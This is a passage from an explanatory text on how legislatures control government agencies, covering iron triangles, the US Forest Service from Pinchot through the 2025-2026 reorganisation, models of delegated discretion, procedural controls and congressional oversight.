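American writers call a partnership between an agency, an interest group and a congressional committee an iron triangle. McCubbins describes the supposed exchange, in which Congress funds the agency, the agency gives the group influence over policy, and the group gives committee members money and electoral support. The political scientist Theodore Lowi added that narrow jurisdictions make this easier, because a bureau that handles one subject attracts few organised interests able to contest its decisions. Agencies also need information and cooperation from the industries they regulate, and long lawsuits against those industries would soon use up their budgets.

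A triangle makes drift harder to reverse because committees can usually keep a bill from coming to a vote. With a friendly committee, the agency in the earlier spatial example might hold policy at 65 even if both chambers and the president wanted 50.

The usual example of an iron triangle involves the US military and its contractors, but Wilson doubted that they controlled as much as people thought. The Army had over 200 manoeuvre battalions in 1955, 174 in 1965, 217 at the height of the Vietnam War and 138 in 1972. The Navy had shrunk from more than 1,000 ships in 1955 to 700 when he wrote. He concluded that presidents, not the military, had mainly decided the total budget. Fewer ships did not necessarily mean less money for shipbuilders, because each ship cost more. Wilson accepted that rivalry between the services often determined how they divided the money and that the government sometimes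 bought weapons wastefully. A triangle might therefore influence which weapons the government buys without controlling how much it spends on defence.

Hugh Heclo's broader criticism, in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978), was that people who looked for closed triangles overlooked the larger, looser networks of specialists, campaigners and officials who moved in and out of most policy debates. Later that year Congress voted to end most economic regulation of the airlines, although most of the large airlines had opposed the change. The agency that had regulated them closed in 1984. Triangles probably last longest where a policy matters a great deal to one group and hardly matters to anyone else.

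### Is it drift if Congress approves?

Carpenter defines an agency's autonomy by politicians' reluctant deference to it. But he also finds that politicians sometimes welcomed agencies' help in writing laws, and a legislator who welcomes a policy is doing more than deferring to it.

Wiley's bureau changed what Congress intended before using its new powers, so the food law Congress passed was not bureaucratic drift. Pinchot's charges for logging, mining and grazing were much closer to drift, since Carpenter says they were never contemplated in the 1905 act. A later Congress could have made the charges lawful policy from then on by endorsing them, but that would not have shown that the coalition of 1905 had agreed to them.

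Legislators may also approve of an agency's departure for different reasons. If their constituents have come to like the policy, the departure is no longer a problem by the test of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. But legislators who still dislike the policy may vote for it because they fear the agency's supporters, in which case they have lost control of the agency. Members of Congress who turned to Wiley's side in 1906 may have believed his evidence or feared the women's clubs. Even those who believed the evidence had formed their opinion partly from studies by his bureau, which wanted the new powers.

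## How did training and promotion shape what US forest rangers did?

When the national forests passed to the Agriculture Department in 1905, Gifford Pinchot's new Forest Service had to manage tens of millions of acres through rangers who often worked far from any superior. The chief might depart from what Congress wanted, or the rangers from what the chief wanted. The service became famous for how faithfully its rangers followed their chiefs, but the training and promotion methods that kept them faithful also made the service slow to change when Congress and the public began to want more from the forests than timber.

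### Pinchot's creed

Congress had said little about what the forests were for. The Organic Administration Act of 1897, as the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, quotes it, named favourable water flows and "a continuous supply of timber". Pinchot, the first chief, supplied most of the rest in a letter he drafted, which the Secretary of Agriculture then sent him as his instructions. Part of it appears in Evergreen Magazine's *The Future of the National Forests*. Under these instructions, all the resources of the forests were for use, with only the restrictions needed to make the use last. Officers were to decide local questions on local grounds and settle conflicts by asking what did the greatest good for the greatest number in the long run, which left foresters to judge what the greatest good was.

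The United States had very few trained foresters at the time, and Pinchot had studied in France. He hired most of the country's foresters and had also shaped how they trained. In 1900 his family paid for a forestry school at Yale, and he helped to found the Society of American Foresters. His rangers had to pass a civil service examination that tested practical skills such as packing a horse and measuring timber, and they carried the *Use Book*, a pocket manual of regulations. President Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910 after a public quarrel with the Interior Secretary, but replaced him with Henry Graves, the first head of the Yale school.

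### Why the rangers did not go their own way

In the 1950s the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the country for his book *The Forest Ranger* (1960). Each ranger ran a district. Several districts made up a national forest, run by a supervisor. Supervisors reported to regional foresters, who reported to the chief in Washington.

Kaufman found that the rangers mostly did what their chiefs wanted, although he had expected such an organisation to fragment. *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a guide to his book from the podcast Talking About Organizations, lists some of his reasons: communication was difficult, local businesses wanted the forest's resources, and rangers had preferences of their own. A ranger also lived among the ranchers and loggers he regulated and might come to see things their way. He could respectably defend ignoring headquarters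 by citing the service's belief in local decisions. Kaufman attributed the rangers' compliance to three sets of devices.

The Forest Service made many decisions before a ranger met the situation, which Kaufman called "preformed" decisions. The manual described the kinds of case likely to arise and the steps to take in each, so the ranger only had to determine "into what category a particular circumstance falls". If a rancher asked to graze more cattle, for example, the ranger could look up the plan for that range and the conditions for a permit. Large timber sales needed a superior's signature, and the budget fixed how much the ranger could spend on each kind of work.

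Superiors also had many ways to notice a ranger who departed from instructions. Each ranger kept a diary of how he spent his working days, which they could compare with his other reports. The US Forest Service's early *Outline Used for Forest Inspections* called for the supervisor or his deputy to inspect every ranger district at least once a year. Members of the public could appeal a ranger's decision, which alerted his superiors to choices they might have missed. Transfers helped too, because a new ranger would discover whatever his predecessor had neglected.

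Most rangers needed little correction, however, because they already wanted to do what the manual told them. Recruits came mainly from forestry schools, and the service then gave them further training, moved them every few years and filled senior posts by promoting its own staff. A ranger who moved from Georgia to Oregon had little time to form close ties in either place, so his colleagues' opinion mattered more to him than his neighbours'. His superiors had usually been rangers themselves, and he had to impress them to be promoted.

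The pressure to fit in extended to rangers' families. According to a history from the Forest History Society (2018), wives housed visiting stockmen and supervisors, and some bought tools with their own money when Washington refused to send more. Supervisors considered it disloyal for a wife to decline to help, and her husband tended not to stay in the service long.

Kaufman studied only five of several hundred districts, and he had no similar agency without these devices for comparison. The service used all of the devices at once, so his study can't show whether training mattered more than inspection. His description of how the devices worked is stronger than his evidence that they caused rangers' obedience.

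### Timber first

After the Second World War, builders wanted more wood than private forests could easily supply. The harvest from national forests rose from about 3.5 billion board feet in 1950 to about 9 billion in 1960. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.) More hikers, hunters and campers were also visiting the forests, and many disliked the logging they saw.

The Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960, which the Forest Service itself had sought, required the service to manage the forests for outdoor recreation, grazing, timber, water, and wildlife and fish. The act didn't rank these uses and let foresters decide how to combine them, so it changed little in practice. Timber harvests continued to rise, to around 12 billion board feet by the late 1960s. In *Perkins v. Bergland* (1979), a federal appeals court found that the act's wording hardly limited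 the agency's discretion.

The Forest Service's preference for timber is difficult to call bureaucratic drift, because the law let the service choose the balance between timber and recreation. Congress also funded timber sales more readily than wildlife or recreation. The economist Randal O'Toole argued in *Reforming the Forest Service* (1988) that the service's budget explained much of the remaining preference, because it could keep part of the receipts from timber sales. His argument is close to Niskanen's view that officials try to increase their budgets. Foresters' training probably made them comfortable with the timber programme, but Congress's funding and the service's share of the receipts also encouraged timber sales.

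The dispute over clear-cutting is a better example of drift. In the 1960s the service began cutting whole stands of trees at once in the Monongahela National Forest in West Virginia, where it had previously selected individual trees to cut. Local hunters and the state legislature objected. Foresters considered clear-cutting sound practice for many kinds of tree, and the service continued.

The 1897 act allowed the service to sell only dead, mature or large trees, and required it to mark each one before sale. The Izaak Walton League, a conservation group, sued. The service argued that foresters should decide when a tree was mature, according to their plans for the forest. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled that "mature" referred to the tree's own growth, which made clear-cutting younger trees illegal. If the old law no longer suited modern forestry, the court said, it was up to Congress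 to change it. As with the 160-acre limit on irrigated farms, officials had stopped following a precise old rule because they thought they knew better, though Congress had funded the timber sales throughout.

The National Forest Management Act of 1976 removed the old restriction and allowed clear-cutting under certain conditions. In return, the service had to write a plan for each forest, consult the public, use specialists from several disciplines, and provide for a diversity of plants and animals. Regulations under the act then required it to maintain viable populations of native vertebrates, which gave the service's opponents a much more definite standard than the 1960 act had.

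The northern spotted owl lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, which contained some of the most valuable timber the Forest Service sold. Environmental groups argued in court that the service's plans would not keep the owl alive. In *Seattle Audubon Society v. Evans* (1991), Judge William Dwyer stopped most new timber sales in the owl's habitat until the service adopted a lawful plan. A 1994 government plan for the region greatly reduced logging. Nationally, the harvest fell from more than 12 billion board feet in the late 1980s to around 4 billion by the mid-1990s.

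### Rangers who changed their minds

In a 1981 national survey, 400 district rangers were asked to rate policies from 1 (favourable) to 5 (unfavourable). They gave increased wood production an average of 2.35. Ben Twight and his colleagues concluded that rangers thought much as loggers and ranchers did and strongly disagreed with environmentalists. The researchers blamed the practices Kaufman had described, which they believed kept people sympathetic to environmental groups from being promoted, and they saw little prospect of change.

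They were wrong within a decade. Brown and Harris (1992), in *The United States Forest Service*, asked rangers the same questions in 1990. The average for wood production had moved to 3.91, well onto the unfavourable side, and the average for more livestock grazing had risen from 2.23 to 3.06. By then some employees had formed an association to campaign for reform, and groups of forest supervisors had written to the chief to complain about the service's direction.

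New recruits can't account for the shift in the surveys, because the rangers surveyed in 1990 had worked for the service for an average of 20.5 years, two years longer than those surveyed in 1981. Either long-serving rangers had changed their minds, or those who joined around 1970 had different views from those who joined in the early 1960s. Rangers didn't differ significantly from forest supervisors on any question in either survey. The opinions of the service's field managers had changed a lot but remained about as uniform as before.

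But Brown and Harris measured opinions, which are only one influence on what rangers do. They quote a reply to Twight from Paul Culhane, who also studied the service and thought its managers had less freedom than ever to ignore pressure from outside groups and follow their own values.

The service also hired more people from outside forestry. In Kaufman's day about 90 per cent of rangers were white male foresters. More recently, only about 40 per cent had trained in forestry, and over 30 per cent were women. Much of the change came from law. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects using several disciplines, and the 1976 act required the same for forest plans. So the service needed wildlife biologists, water specialists and archaeologists.

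Biologists usually couldn't veto a timber sale, but they could put their objections in the official record, and the sale's opponents could use them in court. In 1990 a committee of government scientists under Jack Ward Thomas, a Forest Service biologist, concluded that existing policy put the northern spotted owl at risk. Groups suing the service could then cite the government's own experts. In 1993 Thomas became the first wildlife biologist to serve as chief. Biologists clearly changed decisions here, but mostly because the National Forest Management Act of 1976 gave their findings legal force. Hiring them without such a law might have achieved much less.

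For *The Forest Ranger Revisited*, Christopher Leman returned to Kaufman's five districts in 1981–82 and interviewed the rangers then in charge. In *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later*, Tipple and Wellman (1991) argued that environmental laws and public involvement had opened up the fairly closed system of the 1950s, and that rangers now had to be representative and responsive as well as efficient. The service itself had also weakened some of the devices Kaufman had described by phasing out the diaries and replacing its inspections with management reviews.

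Koontz (2007) surveyed managers in 48 state forest agencies and examined state forest laws in *Federal and state public forest administration in the new millennium*. State foresters faced different legal constraints from federal foresters and dealt with citizens differently. They had more room to rely on professional expertise but less encouragement to consider other people's views, and as a group they did not represent a diverse public. This fits the view that outside law did much to change the federal service, though state forests also differ from national ones in other ways.

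### Controlling the rangers and controlling the service

Forrest Fleischman challenged Kaufman's explanation in *Questioning Kaufman* (2017), arguing that political coalitions across different levels of government matter, as well as an agency's structure. Kaufman replied in *Let's Look Again* that he had only set out to analyse how the organisation influenced the people at its lowest level. He had explained how a chief controls rangers, which is a separate matter from whether Congress controls the chief. If Congress does not, the chief's control over rangers can take the agency further from what Congress intended.

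Suppose forest policy runs from 0, no logging, to 100, the most logging possible, and the law intends 50. Three rangers left to themselves would choose 40, 50 and 75, an average of about 12 points from what the law intends. A chief who wants 65 and has complete control over them would move all three to 65, so tighter control inside the service would increase the average distance to 15 points. If the chief wanted 55, the same control would reduce it to 5.

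It was hard to change the Forest Service's outlook by choosing a different chief, because the service promoted from within and its chiefs had received the same training that made rangers obedient. Until Thomas became chief in 1993, nearly all of them were foresters who had risen through the service, so an administration that wanted a chief with a different outlook had few internal candidates. Kaufman had recognised that an organisation so good at producing agreement might become less open to new ideas.

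The owl case shows that violations of the law can also start above the agency. Judge Dwyer found a deliberate and systematic refusal to obey the wildlife laws, which he attributed to higher authorities in the executive branch, not to the scientists, foresters and rangers. If he was right, the service's internal discipline was working, and it was carrying out orders that broke the law. Congress had also contributed by passing a temporary measure in 1989 that protected timber sales from some of the lawsuits.

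### The reorganisation since 2025

In July 2025 the Agriculture Department announced plans to reorganise itself, including the Forest Service. KUNC's *Forest Service plans to move D.C. headquarters to Salt Lake City* (2026) reports that, by the department's count, 82 per cent of the 14,000 public comments on the proposal were negative. The department went ahead with detailed plans in March 2026. The Forest Service's headquarters would move from Washington to Salt Lake City, 15 state directors would replace the nine regional offices, and 57 research facilities would close. The department later cut the number of closures to 23.

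Congress had restricted this kind of change in its spending laws. According to the National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026), the law covering the Forest Service restricted any reorganisation that affected ten staff or a tenth of a programme's staff. On 13 October 2026 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, blocked the plan and wrote that the department "has almost certainly been violating those restrictions". According to KPCW's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from moving Forest Service headquarters to Utah* (2026), officials said about 250 people would have to move, while the unions and other plaintiffs said thousands. The judge noted that both figures were far above the threshold of ten.

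The department appealed and also asked the judge to lift his order. On 3 December, with the appeal still pending, it replaced the chief, Tom Schultz, a former timber executive and only the third chief from outside the service. His successor, Jacqueline Buchanan, has worked for the service for three decades, according to Utah Public Radio's *Amid reorganization, the U.S. Forest Service has a new chief* (2026).

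Eric Barker reports in *Forest Service organizational shake-up* that the plan would leave individual forests and ranger districts largely as they are. Officials say it will move decisions closer to the land, and removing the regional offices might well spare forest supervisors some reviews. But Jim Caswell, a retired supervisor, told Barker that rules and policies had piled up until "you can hardly move and get things done". Closing regional offices would not repeal those rules and policies, which are what Kaufman called preformed decisions.

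Rangers also need staff to use any discretion the new structure gives them. Without people to survey stands of trees or write environmental analyses, they have fewer real choices. The service's workforce has fallen from more than 39,000 to 33,000 since January 2025, according to AP's *Agriculture secretary says agency is “full-bore ahead” on Forest Service reorganization*.

The new state directors may face more local pressure than the regional foresters did. KPAX's *USDA Forest Service to move headquarters to Salt Lake City* reports that each would oversee forest supervisors and manage relations with state governments, with a small team for legislative affairs and communications. Foresters in the West told Alex Brown, in *USFS shakeup may boost states' role, but concerns linger*, that they expected the service to rely more on the states. Some welcomed this, but others feared that the move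 to Utah, where many leaders dislike federal ownership of land, would weaken the service's control of its forests. The Forest Service that Kaufman studied had transferred its rangers partly to keep them from adopting their neighbours' aims.

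## How do legislatures decide how much discretion to give, and with what conditions?

Congress gave the Forest Service wide discretion in 1960 and attached conditions to it in 1976. Wide discretion lets an agency use its expertise but also pursue its own goals. Political scientists have modelled this trade-off and tried to measure whether legislatures handle it as the models predict.

### A model of discretion

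Suppose the best limit on some pollutant depends on conditions that only the agency can observe. Relative to its usual level, the best limit is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 3. The legislature's loss is the square of the error, so missing by 2 is four times as bad as missing by 1.

If the legislature writes a fixed rule, its best choice is 0, the middle of the range, and its average loss is 3, the variance of the conditions. If it leaves everything to an agency that always wants policy 2 higher than the legislature does, policy is always off by 2 and the loss is 4. The legislature does better with the fixed rule, even though the rule makes no use of what the agency knows. But if the agency wants policy only 1 higher, the loss under full discretion is 1, so the legislature does better with full discretion.

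The legislature can also give discretion up to a limit. Suppose the agency with a bias of 2 may choose any policy up to a ceiling of 1. A third of the time, the right policy is below −1, so the agency can choose the policy it wants, and the loss is 4. The rest of the time, the agency wants a policy above 1 but has to stop there, and the average loss is about 1.3. The overall average loss is about 2.2, which is lower than under either the fixed rule or full discretion.

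No other ceiling would do better. If the agency's bias is *b*, a ceiling at *c* constrains it whenever the right policy is above *c* − *b*. Policy is then fixed at *c*, so *c* should equal the average right policy in those cases, which is halfway between *c* − *b* and 3. That gives *c* = 3 − *b*. The legislature doesn't need a floor, because this agency never wants policy too low.

| Agency's bias | Loss with fixed rule | Loss with full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss with best ceiling |
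|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | none needed | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The legislature's best ceiling falls as the agency's bias grows. When the bias reaches 3, the agency always sets policy at the ceiling and has no discretion. This is the ally principle, the prediction that a legislature gives more discretion to an agency whose aims are closer to its own.

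The uncertainty principle is the prediction that a legislature gives more discretion when it knows less about the right policy. If the conditions ranged from −6 to 6, the loss would be 12 under a fixed rule but still 4 under full discretion for the agency with a bias of 2. The best ceiling would rise from 1 to 4. If the conditions ranged only from −2 to 2, the legislature would do best to give that agency no discretion.

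Real laws contain limits like these. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, cite a law that lets officials set farm price supports only between 60 and 90 per cent of parity, a benchmark for fair farm prices. They use it to qualify the spatial model of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in which the agency could hold policy anywhere from 40 to 70. If the law had allowed only 45 to 55, an agency that wanted 65 would have had to stop at 55, because a court could strike down anything higher without waiting for the politicians to agree. This protection depends on someone bringing a case and on the courts being willing to enforce the limit.

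### Where the ally principle fails

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) complained in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that few models of delegation had gone beyond a standard set of assumptions. They found that surprisingly few results depend on the legislature's dislike of risk. In the example above, the ranking would stay the same even if the loss grew only with the square root of the error, so that large errors mattered relatively little. The loss would then be about 1.15 under the fixed rule. Under full discretion, it would be 1 with a bias of 1 and about 1.41 with a bias of 2.

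The ally principle depends much more on what agencies can do. The model assumes that agencies differ only in their aims, and that each knows the conditions and can produce exactly the policy it chooses. But suppose an agency with a bias of 1 makes blunders that add 2 to the average loss, for a total of 3. A competent agency with a bias of 1.5 produces an average loss of 2.25, so the legislature should prefer it to the closer ally. The legislature may also do better with a more distant agency if that agency works harder to learn the conditions, as with Prendergast's tax inspectors.

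The ally principle can also fail when the right policy can take only a few values. Suppose it is always −3, 0 or 3, and the legislature permits only those three policies. An agency that wants policy to be one unit higher than the right one will still choose correctly, because the next permitted policy is too far up, so the legislature gains nothing by finding a closer ally. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) studied such cases in general in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. They found that when an agency's bias is intermediate, small changes in bias can break the ally principle, the uncertainty principle may also fail, and the legislature would rather appoint an amateur. Kundu modelled the regulation of a firm and found that discretion falls as the regulator's bias grows, as expected, but that the effect of uncertainty about the firm's technology depends on how that uncertainty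 is reduced.

*Rule Versus Discretion* models how firms respond to the legislature's choice of regulator. Firms that are unsure whether the government will regulate them may hold back from investing. The legislature may then do better with a rigid and inefficient rule, or with a regulator whose aims differ from its own. Once the firms have invested, however, the legislature will be tempted to replace that regulator with an ally, and firms that expect this will not invest. The economist Kenneth Rogoff makes a similar argument for a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

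### Do real laws follow the model?

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the predictions on 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They took each law's main provisions from summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, which covers Congress, and calculated the share that gave the executive some authority to decide. They reduced this share in proportion to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, time limits and duties to report. If half of a law's provisions delegate authority and the law has 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, its discretion score is half of 50 per cent, or 25 per cent.

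The average score was 18 per cent. Nine laws scored above 50 per cent, on subjects such as health research, the space programme and military conscription. Twenty-five scored zero, many of them on taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. Epstein and O'Halloran took the laws that scored zero as evidence that Congress doesn't delegate merely to avoid hard choices, since it decided some very contentious matters itself. But legislators like handing out tax cuts and larger pensions, so one who wanted to avoid blame might well keep control of those and delegate the rest.

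When the president's party did not control both chambers, the score was about 4 points lower, a drop of over a fifth of the average. The ally principle predicts this if the president can influence what agencies want. Laws from committees that held more hearings left the executive more discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran used hearings to measure how complicated a subject is, so this result supports the uncertainty principle.

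Epstein and O'Halloran also found that Congress delegated more when the committee that wrote the law had views further from those of its party. Congress can leave the details to a committee instead of an agency, a choice they compare to a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it. But committees have biases too. The agriculture committee, for example, represented farmers much more heavily than Congress as a whole did, and agricultural laws gave the executive considerable discretion.

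The 18 per cent does not mean that Congress made the other 82 per cent of the decisions, because the score gives a provision on the date of a report as much weight as one on national air standards, and a duty to consult as much weight as a veto by Congress. The score is more useful for comparing laws than for deciding whether Congress delegates too much, which is the question behind the courts' nondelegation doctrine. Even the comparisons are uncertain, because Congress passed different kinds of law in different periods. Discretion was high during the 1960s, when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, but Congress also created many new social programmes in those years, which may explain some of the discretion. Lavertu reanalysed 247 of the laws and found that public attention to an issue predicted delegation more robustly than divided government did.

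In *Deliberate Discretion* (2002), the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan measured discretion by counting words, because they reasoned that a longer law generally gives more detailed instructions. To compare laws on the same subject, they used US state laws on managed care in Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. In the chapter *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, they argued that conflict with the agency is one of four factors that affect how detailed a law is. For instance, legislators who distrust an agency also need the time and staff to write a detailed law, and both chambers have to agree on it. Legislatures that disagreed with the governor's party tended to write longer laws mainly in states where they had enough time and staff.

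The study of 19 parliamentary democracies looked at labour laws, because it had no equivalent of Medicaid to compare. These laws tended to be longer under coalition and minority governments than under single-party majorities. A party that governs alone can usually trust its own minister to fill in the details, but a coalition party may want to bind a minister from another party. Ireland's law against sexual harassment was precise, for example, while Germany's was much more open to interpretation.

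But countries also draft laws differently. Ireland has a common-law tradition, in which legislatures tend to write longer statutes, whereas German legislators often rely on general principles in existing codes. Huber and Shipan controlled for legal tradition in their statistical analysis, but a comparison of Ireland and Germany alone can't separate the effect of tradition from the effect of distrust.

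A law's length can also be a misleading guide to discretion within a single country. The Reclamation Act set its 160-acre limit in a few words, while a long law may mostly give the agency powers. According to Wikisum's *Deliberate discretion*, a set of student notes on the book, longer laws generally contained more about what to do than about how to do it. This supports using word counts as a rough measure of policy instructions, but not of the procedures an agency must follow. Word counts also can't show whether the agency obeyed the law.

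### Stacking the deck

Over the period Epstein and O'Halloran studied, the share of provisions that delegated authority stayed fairly constant, but the constraints on that authority increased. Many of the constraints were procedural. More than half of the laws required reports, and almost four in five set rules for the agency's decisions beyond those of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

That act requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone, and explain the final version, a process called notice and comment. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that such duties help politicians keep control without studying each decision. The agency can't surprise politicians with a finished policy, and groups that dislike the proposal have time to complain, which is the basis of fire-alarm oversight. Courts can also examine the reasons the agency has to give.

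They also argued that a legislature can choose procedures that favour the groups it wanted to help, which they called stacking the deck. For example, it can decide who bears the burden of proof. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show that it is safe and effective, so a drug without enough evidence stays off the market. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk, and without that evidence the chemical stayed on sale. If the procedures work as intended, the agency will keep serving the favoured groups as conditions change, without further instructions from the legislature.

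Procedures differ from a ceiling because they change what the agency wants or hears. According to Wikisum's notes, the political scientist Kathleen Bawn argued that procedures affect how strongly each group's views reach the agency, and therefore which policy it prefers. But she thought that closer political control reduces the expertise an agency can use. In the model, a procedure that cut the agency's bias from 2 to 1 would reduce the legislature's loss under full discretion from 4 to 1. If the procedure also left the agency knowing nothing about the conditions, the agency would set policy at 1 every time, and the loss would return to 4.

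In 1989 Congress ordered new fees for doctors under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, partly to pay family doctors more relative to surgeons. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, found that during notice and comment the agency in charge was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those Congress meant to help. If the procedure had worked in favour of the doctors Congress meant to help, the agency should have been most responsive to them.

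This is good evidence against the idea that notice and comment automatically favours a law's intended beneficiaries. Anyone can comment, and a surgeon facing a large cut has more reason to do so than a family doctor expecting a modest rise. But Balla studied only one reform, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. Some members may even have wanted it to soften the cuts. A burden of proof would be a fairer test of deck-stacking, because it helps one side regardless of who comments.

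Comments seem to influence some rules. Maraam Dwidar describes her study of about 350 proposed rules in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). She measured how much wording from interest group coalitions' comments reappeared in the final rules. Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a business and an advocacy group, had more influence, but having more money or business members did not increase a coalition's influence. Shared wording can't prove influence, since a group may ask for something the agency already planned to do. Still, her results suggest that agencies respond to broad support, which a group can have whether or not Congress meant to favour it.

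### Agencies that run their own procedures

The agency usually carries out the procedures that are supposed to control it. Potter (2014), in *Writing the Rules of the Game*, points out that the agency decides how long to take comments, whether to hold hearings and when to publish a proposal, for example just before Congress goes into recess. Potter had reviewed agencies' rules at the White House before becoming a political scientist, and found officials skilled at choosing when and how to present an issue to her.

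Potter examined 5,090 rules that 24 agencies proposed between 2000 and 2010, and estimated each agency's politics from its employees' campaign contributions. The average comment period was 58 days. Agencies furthest from the political centre of Congress accepted public comments for about three days longer than those closest to it, or five days longer on significant rules. She argues that agencies use the extra time to gather allies. In 2011, for instance, an Environmental Protection Agency official defended a rule on power plants before the House by citing more than 800,000 comments in favour of controls on mercury.

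Three days is a small difference, and an agency that sincerely wanted more advice on a disputed rule would also allow more time. In the same data, the longest rules had comment periods about 18 days longer than the shortest, as one would expect if agencies mainly wanted to gather information.

Her evidence on delay, in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, is stronger. 

Potter analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to disagree with the agency, and the complexity of the rules did not explain the difference. She concludes that agencies hurry rules through when politicians are friendly and otherwise wait for the political climate to improve.

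Delay can have other causes, however. Feinstein and Wood (2023) found that agencies whose political appointees and career staff lean in opposite political directions also make rules slowly, which gives appointees more time to hear from outside experts who share their politics. These agencies are no less likely than others to complete the rules they propose. If staff were stalling to defeat the appointees' rules, more of those rules would probably fail.

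Potter's book *Bending the Rules* (2019) extended the argument to how agencies write. It found that the explanations attached to proposed rules were longer when courts were active in the agency's field, and also when Congress was hostile and interest groups were likely to object. Potter suggests that long explanations partly serve to discourage scrutiny. The law professor Bernard Bell disagrees in his review, arguing that agencies may write more only because judges demand detailed reasons. He argues that obscure writing would hardly put off a court, since the lawyers challenging a rule will explain what is wrong with it. An agency that wanted to hide a rule from Congress could more easily make the summary hard to read, but the summaries were not significantly less readable when Congress was hostile. Bell finds Potter's evidence on other tactics more convincing.

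The theory is also hard to refute if both long and short comment periods count as tactics. In earlier work, Potter found longer periods when Congress was distant, while the Niskanen Center's account of the book describes shorter ones under pressure from interest groups. An agency might sensibly do either, depending on whether it expects more allies or opponents to comment, so a convincing test requires predicting which it will choose.

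Most of these results concern how agencies handle procedures and don't show that agencies get the policies they want. To connect the two, Potter followed one rule, on calorie labels in restaurants, through years of rulemaking. She accepts that agencies are more constrained with procedures than without them, but her evidence counts against the stronger claim that a legislature can rely on procedures to produce the outcome it wants.

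Congress can limit an agency's control over timing by writing a deadline into the law. If it doesn't, the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that the agency act within a reasonable time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. In Potter's data, rules with a statutory deadline had comment periods about seven days shorter. But *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, which examined rules on healthcare and homeland security, found that deadlines and instructions from above reduced agencies' ability and incentive to analyse their decisions well. A legislature that sets deadlines to keep control of an agency may therefore lose some of the expertise that led it to delegate.

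## Does Congress control its agencies, or do they run on their own?

Congress sets procedures such as notice and comment in advance. It can also monitor an agency afterwards and punish it by cutting its budget, investigating it or taking away some of its powers. Until about 1980, most scholars thought it seldom did so. Committees held few hearings to review agencies' work, approved budgets and nominees with little inquiry, and often knew little about what the agencies did. James Q. Wilson wrote in 1980 that regulatory agencies "operate with substantial autonomy".

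Weingast and Moran quoted Wilson in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) but argued that the same facts would appear if Congress had firm control. An agency whose budget depends on a subcommittee will try to please it without being told to. Members can influence the president's choice of nominee well before the confirmation hearing, and their staff can keep in touch with the agency informally. Hearings then serve mainly as a punishment, which Congress will rarely need to use if agencies fear it.

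### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered another reason why hearings were scarce. They distinguished two ways to watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, a committee inspects some of the agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what the agency is doing and to complain to the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Members then respond to the complaints. Congress prefers fire-alarm oversight, according to Wikisum's notes on the article.

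Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, and 20 of them hurt constituents of some member of Congress. A committee that inspects 100 decisions at random will find about two of the 20, along with 98 that trouble nobody. If constituents complain about half of the 20, the committee will learn of ten without inspecting any. Its members can also take credit for helping the people who complained.

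The committee, however, hears only from people who notice the harm and know how to complain. It also has to decide whom to believe, since a company may protest any rule that costs it money, whether or not the agency has departed from the law. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, noted that some scholars expect expert officials to mislead legislators so thoroughly that delegation amounts to abdication, while others assume that oversight solves the problem. Who is right depends partly on whether legislators can learn anything reliable from the complaints. Someone in Congress also has to act on a complaint, and Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew far less about which members do so than about the procedures that let groups complain.

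### Why obedience and neglect can look alike

Counting hearings can't settle the argument. In the earlier example, the law sets pollution policy at 50 and the agency wants 65. Suppose a committee wants 50 and can restore it by holding hearings, but considers the trouble of holding them as bad as a 5-point departure from 50. It will tolerate anything up to 55, so the agency sets policy at 55 and the committee holds no hearings.

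Now suppose hearings are such a burden that the committee would hold them only to move policy by more than 30 points. The agency can set policy at 65, where it wants it, and again the committee holds no hearings. The record of hearings is the same in both cases, even though the committee has a lot of control in the first and none in the second. Political scientists call this problem observational equivalence.

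A change in the committee's membership can reveal the difference. If new members want policy at 40, the agency whose committee can easily hold hearings has to move from 55 to 45, while the agency whose committee finds hearings hard to hold can stay at 65. Hearings may also surge during the change, because an agency still at 55 is now 15 points from what the committee wants. Weingast and Moran looked for this pattern at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which many people in the late 1970s considered the worst example of an agency out of control.

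### The Federal Trade Commission and the "national nanny"

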